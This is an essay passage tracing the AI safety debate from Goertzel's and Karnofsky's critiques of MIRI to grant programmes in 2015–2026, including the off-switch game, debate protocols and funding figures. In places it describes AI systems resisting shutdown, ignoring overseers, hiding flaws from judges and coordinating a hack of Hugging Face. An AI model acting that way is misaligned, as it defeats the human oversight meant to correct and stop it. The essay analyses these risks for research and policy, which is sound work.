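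| Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and progress to that point would be fairly gradual. |
| A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very probably lead to an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. | Unknown. The odds depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify. |

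Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if all four premises are true. He mainly objected that the institute had shown only that a catastrophe was possible but spoke as if it were nearly certain. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction.

Goertzel had heard the premise about random minds many times. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and then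 raise it carefully. By his account, she fell back on arguing that some risk remained and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel was right that the odds of a random mind being friendly are a poor guide to a mind that people design. Yudkowsky's dispute with Hibbard about smiling faces had already produced a better argument, that designers can aim at friendly goals and still end up with others because many different goals fit the same training. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's post made a similar reply to his claim that values are robust. The reader thought the main danger was that putting roughly human values into a program is hard and that most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty. The robustness of values among people, who have similar brains and grow up among other people, is weak evidence that values would be robust in a machine.

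The fallback argument, "better safe than sorry", is also stronger than Goertzel allowed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an advanced AGI has a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and that half of all hard takeoffs without a proof of safety end in extinction. The risk of extinction is then 25%, which is far from "almost sure", but switching the machine on would still be reckless. Goertzel's criticism works better as a defence of his own work in 2010, since a program less able than a small child is much less likely to take off than one that matches a brilliant adult.

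### Waiting for a proof

Goertzel wrote that if the institute was right, nobody should work on practical AGI projects or even publish theories about how to build AGI. Researchers should instead look for a design they could prove safe in advance. He doubted that such a design existed.

A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions. A real computer obeys the laws of physics, which physicists have often revised. The proof would also need an exact definition of the goal, and Goertzel thought human values were too vague and changeable for that, since people grasp them largely through experience and empathy. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing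 power to build.

Goertzel therefore saw the difficulty of proving safety as a reason not to wait for a proof. If a proof is impossible, requiring one before anyone builds AGI is a permanent ban. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, but denied that the only alternatives were throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly into the unknown. They proposed ways to make a good outcome more likely. Someone who believes that an AGI not proven safe would almost certainly kill everyone will draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty and accept the ban.

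A ban would mean losing a great deal if Goertzel was right about the benefits of advanced AGI. He expected it to cure diseases, greatly extend life, invent better technology and protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He doubted that unaided human minds could cope with the century's risks. He told the reader who had mentioned the Holocaust that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma".

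Both delaying AGI and rushing it put lives at risk, even if we count only people now alive. Around 55 million people died in 2010, out of a world population of nearly 7 billion. Even if AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would still have been worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, because 0.8% of 7 billion is about 56 million. Goertzel's argument from lost lives therefore succeeds only if waiting would reduce the risk very little, which he believed but did not show.

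Goertzel wanted researchers to learn about the risk by building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot helpers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. They would develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and stop dangerous technologies. Goertzel thought any decision made at that stage would be better informed than one made in 2010.

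Much of Goertzel's plan was sensible, but humanity as a whole has not made the decision it called for. Companies have kept building more powerful models without agreeing on a theory of the models' ethics, so studying early systems has not led to the pause for reflection that he described.

### Thirty-three people and $25 million

Goertzel also estimated the cost of rapid progress on his own design. He wanted ten programmers to develop the AI, five to make the software run efficiently on many machines, five for robotics and five for a virtual world. Five support staff, two coordinators and a business manager would bring the total to 33. At an average of $130,000 each, the staff would cost about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and offices would raise that to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought a team outside the United States could do it for as little as $10 million.

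He bet that this would produce an AGI toddler, though he said it might take seven or eight years. The estimate was probably far too optimistic. OpenCog never became a human-level AGI, and the systems that later came closest to general ability were large neural networks, some of which cost more than $100 million to train.

One reader was glad that Goertzel lacked the money, because nobody had solved Friendly AI. Goertzel himself described the obstacle to funding as pessimism about how soon human-level AI could be built. He had spoken to a number of people who were interested in the project and could afford to fund all of it. If they asked an AI expert at their local university, he wrote, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Even the optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, which gave an investor little reason to act before about 2025.

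By Goertzel's account, donors hesitated because they thought AGI was too hard to build. He gave no example of a donor who had refused because AGI was too hard to make safe. He also wrote that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and that he was glad only a small part of the futurist community did, so his complaint was mostly about harm that had not yet happened.

### What Muehlhauser conceded

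Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, took up the dispute in early 2012. In a published dialogue, he and Goertzel agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome would require careful effort. Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition with no such argument behind it. He added that he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

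Muehlhauser largely conceded the point. He said the belief was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to work through the arguments and write up his conclusions. He too found it frustrating that the institute's supporters referred critics to a huge collection of blog posts instead of a single paper.

Muehlhauser's admission shows that the institute had been more confident in public than its published arguments justified, but the lack of a good paper doesn't make its belief false. One reader supplied the missing argument in a few lines. A hard takeoff would make an AI immensely powerful, and its goals would then become fixed. Its pursuit of those goals would be horrible unless they included everything people value, and it would have little chance of arriving at human values by itself. The argument is clear enough,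 but it assumes the hard takeoff that Goertzel disputed.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a superintelligent machine could pursue a pointless goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser, like Yudkowsky, thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal. Goertzel suspected that no real intelligence runs entirely on explicit goals, and that one which interacted freely with the world would drift away from a goal so "out of sync with the Cosmos". He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said that Bostrom might be right that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, but that he didn't care what was possible in principle.

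Goertzel had a fair point that showing something could happen is different from predicting that it will. But he was building the system, and his own reassurance also relied on intuition. When neither side has a rigorous argument, the size of the possible loss is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify telling Goertzel, whose program was small and unfinished, that his success would kill everyone.

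### Karnofsky's doubt about an untested theory

GiveWell had started by looking for charities with proven results, mostly in areas such as international aid, but its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Over the next two years he interviewed its staff, read most of what it had written and argued with its supporters.

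Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, asked readers to imagine that the institute builds a vastly superhuman AGI. It has a formal argument that the AGI's goals are friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then switches the AGI on. Karnofsky estimated a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as that from an unfriendly AGI.

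Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the figure, but he gave several ways for the theory to fail. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai comparing the task to cryptography, where researchers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure and still publish proofs that contain errors or use the wrong definition of security. The designers of a Friendly AI might also define their values correctly and find that those values lead to disaster when a machine carries them out. Or the AGI's model of the world might have a flaw that appears only after the AGI has transformed its surroundings. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and correct mistakes along the way.

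Yudkowsky had already written that people might get only one attempt, so he and Karnofsky agreed about much of the difficulty. But a 90% chance of failure does not make the research worthless. If an AGI without a theory of Friendliness would fail 99% of the time and one with the theory 91% of the time, the theory would save the world in 8% of cases, a benefit hardly any charity could match. For his objection to count against the research, Karnofsky needed to show that something safer was available or that the research would make matters worse.

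### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AI as a "tool" than as an "agent". An agent, as he used the word, calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, while a tool also makes this calculation but only displays the result. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can then change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver into following its advice.

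Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so, and he expected AGI to be the same. People could experiment with a tool-AGI and examine its predictions before anybody acted on them. They could even use it to work on Friendliness, which might make all the earlier theory obsolete. Because the institute seemed to assume that an AGI must be an agent, he thought it was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind. He concluded that the institute's work would increase the risk if it had any effect, though he thought it far more likely to have none.

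Whether he was right depends partly on who would listen to the institute. In the example above, suppose that a tool-AGI leads to disaster 30% of the time, and that half of all developers will build an agent whatever anyone says. If that half all use the theory of Friendliness, the overall risk falls by half of 8 points, or 4. The other half would have built tools. If the theory gives a tenth of them enough confidence to build agents instead, the risk from those who switch rises from 30% to 91%, which raises the overall risk by 0.5 × 0.1 × 61, or about 3 points. The theory is then slightly helpful. If a fifth switch, the increase is about 6 points, and the theory does net harm. These numbers are invented, and Karnofsky had no evidence on how many developers the institute would persuade.

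Karnofsky had tested the idea in 2011 on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. In their jointly edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn pointed out that a tool is unstable because anybody could connect it to a trivial program that repeatedly asks for the best next action and carries it out. He imagined a program that asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competing groups would also want to avoid having their machines wait for people. Karnofsky agreed that a tool-AGI would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he did not expect greedy or malicious users to bother with a theory of Friendliness, so he thought security measures would be more useful against them.

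Both predictions have proved partly right. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky expected. But customers wanted work done without having to check every step, so developers connected the models to programs that carry out their suggestions and return the results, in a loop much like Tallinn's. The tool stage let researchers experiment, but it did not remove the need to make agents safe.

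### Would more money have helped?

Tallinn put the chance of an AGI disaster during the century in double digits. He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even when the timing isn't ideal, and he thought that "sitting and doing nothing is much worse". Karnofsky replied that people who know nothing about bombs may not help by collecting ideas for a bomb squad that might or might not be on its way, and that they would do better to work on something else. Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He went further and doubted that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what actually happened.

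Tallinn's reply is a good argument that somebody should work on the problem, but it doesn't show that a donor should give to this organisation, which might go on doing the same work.

The institute's answers suggested that this was likely. In February 2011 it told GiveWell that it was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, so even the low figure covered its spending. According to interview notes by Karnofsky (2011), the staff had no immediate plans for more money. They liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and for hiring exceptional people, and they were thinking about better living and working space. A project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the theory and the team. Tallinn also thought the institute had enough for its current work, though he wanted it to consider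 how more money could speed up the search for answers.

The institute's staff told Karnofsky that they did not rely on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. They therefore needed to show that they were good at the work, and Karnofsky found their case for this weak. He saw few publications or expert endorsements, and no invention that had impressed outsiders. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He suggested that people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to produce something useful in a harmless area, such as speech recognition. The staff feared that publishing general knowledge about building AGI would speed up the development of unsafe AGI.

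Tallinn objected that nobody demands a commercial by-product from the search for a cure. The objection is fair, and a rule that only people with impressive achievements may start a new field would prevent some fields from starting. But because the institute was secretive, donors had few ways to tell whether it was making hidden progress or none. In 2012 Karnofsky advised people who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction to set money aside for future organisations. He thought withholding money from the institute would do more for its mission than donating, partly because it would put pressure on the institute to improve, though he did not want it to lose all its funding.

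Muehlhauser accepted many of the criticisms, especially those about past incompetence. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that the institute was making comprehensive changes. Karnofsky had expected some improvement from the new leadership and counted Muehlhauser's openness in the institute's favour. In this case, a public refusal to fund research on a hard problem probably helped the organisation doing the research.

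### The meeting of October 2013

By the time the critics and the institute met again, on 27 October 2013, the institute had become MIRI and had a clearer use for money. MIRI (2014) describes the meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Yudkowsky laid out a plan to hold research workshops, bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them. Muehlhauser had switched MIRI's focus to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because he thought nobody else would do it and partly because it attracted more talented people and more interest from academics.

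Karnofsky asked whether this work would improve the outcome of AI and whether MIRI was recruiting the right people. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills. Yudkowsky had little hope that giving his results to a typical AGI team would make its system safe, because he thought a team would have to build safety in from the beginning. The value of MIRI's research therefore depended on a careful team building the first AGI, either at MIRI or elsewhere.

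In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky also comes closest to answering Karnofsky's 90% figure. He thought that a team that understood its design well enough to guarantee a 90% chance of success could almost certainly raise that to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. On this view, the probability of failure is either very high or very low, depending on whether people really understand the system. He did not believe that testing alone could give even a 90% guarantee. A system that behaves well 10,000 times in a simulation may behave differently when it becomes superintelligent, because its circumstances and abilities have changed.

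Steinhardt and Amodei replied that an AI too brittle to cope with such changes would probably fail at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that failed predictions correct an AI's mistaken beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its mistaken goals. This strong reply weakens Karnofsky's hope that experiments would supply the missing feedback, but it doesn't show that MIRI could reach the level of understanding Yudkowsky described.

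In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader asked why anyone should donate if multiplying a huge benefit by a tiny probability was not allowed. The answer was that people would expect paid researchers and workshops to make progress on an ordinary mathematical problem. This is a better case for donating than Tallinn's because, on this argument, money changes how much work gets done. But it doesn't show that progress on the mathematics would make AI safer.

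### Karnofsky's change of mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky (2016) described how his views had changed over several years. He had thought that he and most of MIRI's supporters disagreed mainly about whether to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He had also assumed that AI experts who ignored the institute had good reasons, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know the field and saw the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), he concluded that these experts had no decisive answer to the institute. He now considered the risks of advanced AI an outstanding cause for donors.

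By then he was leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 for general support, about as much as the institute's annual budget in 2011. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research, after asking its technical advisers and outside academics to review recent papers. It judged that MIRI had made limited progress on its main research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It made the grant anyway, partly because MIRI had helped to draw attention to the problem and bring people into the field, and partly because its judgment of the research might be wrong.

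In its appeal for donations that autumn, MIRI said it was still fairly short of funds and that gifts would strongly affect its hiring over the next two years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that the research had at least a modest chance of proving extremely valuable.

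This resembles the argument from small chances that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012, but Open Philanthropy also had a favourable assessment from someone qualified to judge the work, and a grantee with plans to expand. It gave MIRI more than $2 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. By then it was also consulting a committee of people from the effective altruism movement on the size of such grants.

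## Grant programmes for AI safety research since 2015

Before 2015, most of the argument about making AI safe was between one small institute and its critics. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before by Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, took the subject to mainstream AI researchers. It held a conference in Puerto Rico, published an open letter with a list of problems to work on, and within days had $10 million to fund the work.

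### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins with the benefits of AI. It says that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and that people might eradicate disease and poverty with AI's help. It then recommends research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and it does not claim that the research would be especially hard.

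This mild wording let people with very different views sign, since they had to accept only that the research was worth doing. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and more than 8,000 people eventually joined them. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Hibbard and Goertzel, who had disagreed for years about how to make AI safe.

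Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote the accompanying list of problems with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, and they published it under the same title in 2016. They divided the work on reliable systems into four parts. Verification means proving that the software meets its specification. For a self-driving car, this could mean proving that it always brakes when its sensors report an obstacle. Validity means having the right specification, since a car could obey a rule against collisions by never leaving the garage. Security means preventing people from tampering with the car, and control means that its owner can still correct or stop it once it is moving.

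The letter quickly attracted money. By 15 January, Elon Musk had given $10 million for a grant programme, mostly for technical research (CSER 2015). Musk said he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers" that safety was important. In December he also helped to found OpenAI, whose backers pledged $1 billion, about a hundred times the size of his gift. The same worry about safety thus led him to support capability research as well.

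### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known argument against AI safety research in March 2015. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle and crowd the planet, but nobody had landed there yet, so he saw no productive way to work on the problem. Ng was claiming both that the danger was distant and that early work would achieve little.

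Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison, because companies and governments are spending heavily to build more capable AI, while nobody is spending heavily to move billions of people to Mars. Russell compared AI development to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

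This answers the claim about distance, but not the claim about early work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of safety research is five times as productive once researchers have advanced systems to study, and that this later work has a 50% chance of coming in time. A later year is then worth 2.5 early ones, which favours waiting. But if the field will have done a hundred times as much work by then, Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model cuts the value of the later year to 0.025 of an early one. Waiting makes sense only if early research is almost useless or the field will stay small.

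FLI gave Cotton-Barratt a grant to study how to divide effort between near and distant problems. He wrote in his project summary that people tend to neglect distant problems because they find questions close at hand easier to answer. But work on a distant problem can also happen later, when more people will be available, while work on a near one has to happen now or not at all. He expected the first superintelligent systems to be many years away and to use different architectures from those of 2015.

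Ng had a point about methods, since much of what researchers could study in 2015 has little bearing on large language models. He was less convincing about timing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were far from superintelligent, but keeping AI agents within their instructions had become a practical problem only eleven years after his comparison.

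### What the 2015 grants paid for

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's AI safety research programme. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute announced plans to give about $7 million to 37 of them. Its archive now records $6.5 million, an average of about $176,000 per team. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it considered the round an important step for a new field. The largest grant was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

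The topics ranged from current problems to distant ones. Heather Roff studied how to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions. Alex Aiken proposed to build software that reasons about probabilities, with a mathematical proof that it does so correctly. At MIRI, Benja Fallenstein studied how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, wanted systems to detect situations their designers had not anticipated, then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

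Russell led one of the projects on learning what people want. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game, a small mathematical model of when a machine has reason to let people turn it off. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits and the owner knows which case is real, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

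The result depends on the robot's doubt and the owner's judgment. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to ignore her once e exceeds 0.4. If the robot becomes certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by asking. The theorem is correct and clarified what a safe design would need, but it does not show how to give a large neural network the right kind of doubt, a limitation it shares with much of the early mathematical work.

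### Turning alignment into questions for other fields

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on it, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that this was modest beside the £59 million that ARIA, another British agency, had announced for its Safeguarded AI programme. The Alignment Project's supporters included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic.

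The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and the other is to design systems that do not try. Few mathematicians or economists could start work on either goal as it stands, so the institute's staff broke them into questions for particular disciplines. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, also from the institute, has eleven areas, which the staff chose because they thought the safety community underrated them.

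*Cognitive Science* covers the systematic mistakes people make when judging a model's answers during training. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute wants rules and incentives that lead AI agents to behave well even when they act strategically. *Learning Theory* covers cases like the one Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about, in which a model does well on its training examples but behaves unsafely elsewhere.

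The agenda for *Computational Complexity Theory*, the study of how much computation a problem requires, includes detailed questions about "debate". In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Researchers hope that people can judge a debate about a question they could not answer themselves. If an answer rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, no judge could check the million claims at the bottom. But if one debater can point out the faulty claim at each level, the judge only has to follow one path of six steps.

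The scheme fails when a dishonest debater builds an argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. If one claim in the million is false, a random check of a hundred claims has a 0.01% chance of finding it. In 2025 researchers proposed a variant in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. They proved that honest answers should win under certain conditions, but the proof relies on an opponent whose computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The institute suspects that this exponential growth is unavoidable and asks theorists to prove it or find a counterexample, and to identify which natural assumptions would allow a faster method.

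Another question is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and an AI system offers three pieces of evidence, each nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the three are independent, the odds rise to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and the claim is 99.9% likely to be true. If all three come from the same source, the odds are only 9 to 1, and the claim is 90% likely to be true. A judge who wrongly assumes independence will think the chance of error is 1 in 730 when it is 1 in 10.

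A complexity theorist can work on these problems without having a view about superintelligence, which is a great advantage for recruiting. The problems also give outsiders a place to begin, which people have long complained the subject lacks. But solving all of them would not solve alignment. The theorems describe ideal players, and real models may not play that way. Human judges also tend to share the same biases, so consulting more of them may not correct their mistakes.

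### Sixty projects

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards on 20 February 2026. New supporters had raised total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects.

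LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, an approach similar to Karnofsky's preference for tools. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget.

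OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were chosen. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". That is a good reason to pay outsiders, because a company has little incentive to prepare for the failure of its own methods. OpenAI also gains some credit as a responsible company for a sum that is small beside its other spending, but this doesn't make the research worse.

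It is too early to judge the results. By September 2026, at least one paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), had acknowledged a grant from the project. (Midtraining is a stage between a language model's first training on general text and its final training as an assistant.) Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, also helped pay for the paper, so even a very good result would not show what the British money achieved alone.

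In February the UK AI Security Institute promised to take applications for another round of grants in the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grants. This is awkward for a programme that encouraged mathematicians and economists to change fields, because an economist who spends a year learning about alignment needs some confidence that there will be more money when the first grant runs out.

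### How much money and how many people

Estimates of spending on safety research vary with the definition. For 2024, Transformer counted about $12 million of Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same organisation and year, about fourteen times as much, because it also includes security work and "fieldbuilding", meaning training and recruitment.

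| What the figure covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight (Transformer) | 2024 | About $12 million |
| The same funder's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (Coefficient Giving) | 2024 | $168 million |
| As above | 2025 | $351 million |
| As above | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |
| The Alignment Project's first round (UK AI Security Institute) | 2025–26 | £27 million |
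| US private investment in AI of every kind (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | $285.9 billion |

The last figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It is about 815 times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety in the same year. The two are not directly comparable, because the investment figure covers all kinds of AI business as well as capability research, while the $351 million excludes all other donors and the companies' own safety teams. The ratio still fairly indicates how small philanthropic spending on safety is compared with commercial investment in AI.

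By a rough count, the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical areas of AI safety, up from about 100. Companies do not publish comparable numbers for capability research, and the same person at an AI company may do both safety and capability work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She wrote that the companies' investment in safety staff looked like a "rounding error" beside what they spend on making their systems more powerful.

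The trend matters more than the ratio for judging whether difficulty discourages people. Technical safety staff doubled in three years, and the largest funder doubled its commitments in one, while people constantly described alignment as unsolved and hard. The difficulty did not keep these staff or their funders away, though this does not show that talk of difficulty caused the growth. Rapid progress in AI made the problem look urgent, and Coefficient Giving gives that as its main reason for speeding up.

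### Did the money produce false solutions?

Yudkowsky had warned that a sudden $100 million would draw in scientists who did not care about the problem and would bury the field in false results. The 2015 grants were a weak test of this warning because they totalled less than a tenth of that sum. They did attract newcomers, some of whom did sound work. Dietterich, for example, later published methods that let a program detect inputs belonging to no category it has learned. Other grantees, such as Grace and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, were already committed to the subject and stayed in it. Their success shows that the selectors chose well, but it does not show how money affects people with no prior interest.

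The funders' review covers how projects were selected. Open Philanthropy thought it possible, though unlikely, that its adviser Dario Amodei had prevented grants to projects that would have harmed the field. It also thought that help with budgets had preserved some value in about ten projects. FLI does not appear to have published an evaluation of what the research found, which would require following the 37 teams for several years and, ideally, comparing them with some of the rejected applicants. None of the projects is known to have produced a false solution that developers went on to use, though false results that nobody used could easily have gone unnoticed.

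The Alignment Project tested more of the prediction. Applications outnumbered the people who had been working full-time on technical safety three years earlier, so most applicants must have come from outside the field. This would have confirmed Yudkowsky's fears about motives. However, the UK AI Security Institute was recruiting from the kinds of fields in which he thought the necessary knowledge was scattered. Its staff turned down more than nine in ten applications. Shortlisted applicants worked on their plans with a sponsor for four weeks, and the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for monthly payments in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. These rules make it hard to get paid without doing the work. They are less useful against a careful proof that rests on an unrealistic assumption, because its writer can meet every milestone.

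Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026 is the first test at the scale Yudkowsky had in mind. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. The Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, and approval came twelve days after the first conversation.

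Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when the Alignment Project began. The two sides took six weeks to agree, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, not on the quality of its findings. Resolution also counts evidence of why alignment is hard as a success, which reduces the temptation to announce a solution it does not have.

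Most of the biggest recipients were working on AI safety before they got the money, unlike the scientists Yudkowsky describes, who take up safety when funding appears. Irving helped invent the debate approach to AI safety in 2018, and Redwood Research, which received more than $70 million for two years, already had a record in the field. The risk of attracting people mainly interested in the money is greater for less senior posts, which a growing organisation has to fill quickly and in large numbers. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, extra money may just raise salaries or lower standards.

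At least one success supports Yudkowsky's advice to give modest grants to curious people without a track record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to some Stanford students who wanted to run a summer programme as a side project. The programme grew into MATS, now one of the main training programmes for alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS as an important grantee that didn't look important at first. Funders remember such cases better than the side projects that failed, so this one shows that small speculative grants can work but not how often they do.

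### Safetywashing

Critics also worry about sound research being mislabelled. They call it "safetywashing" to present work that mainly makes AI more capable as work that makes it safer. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

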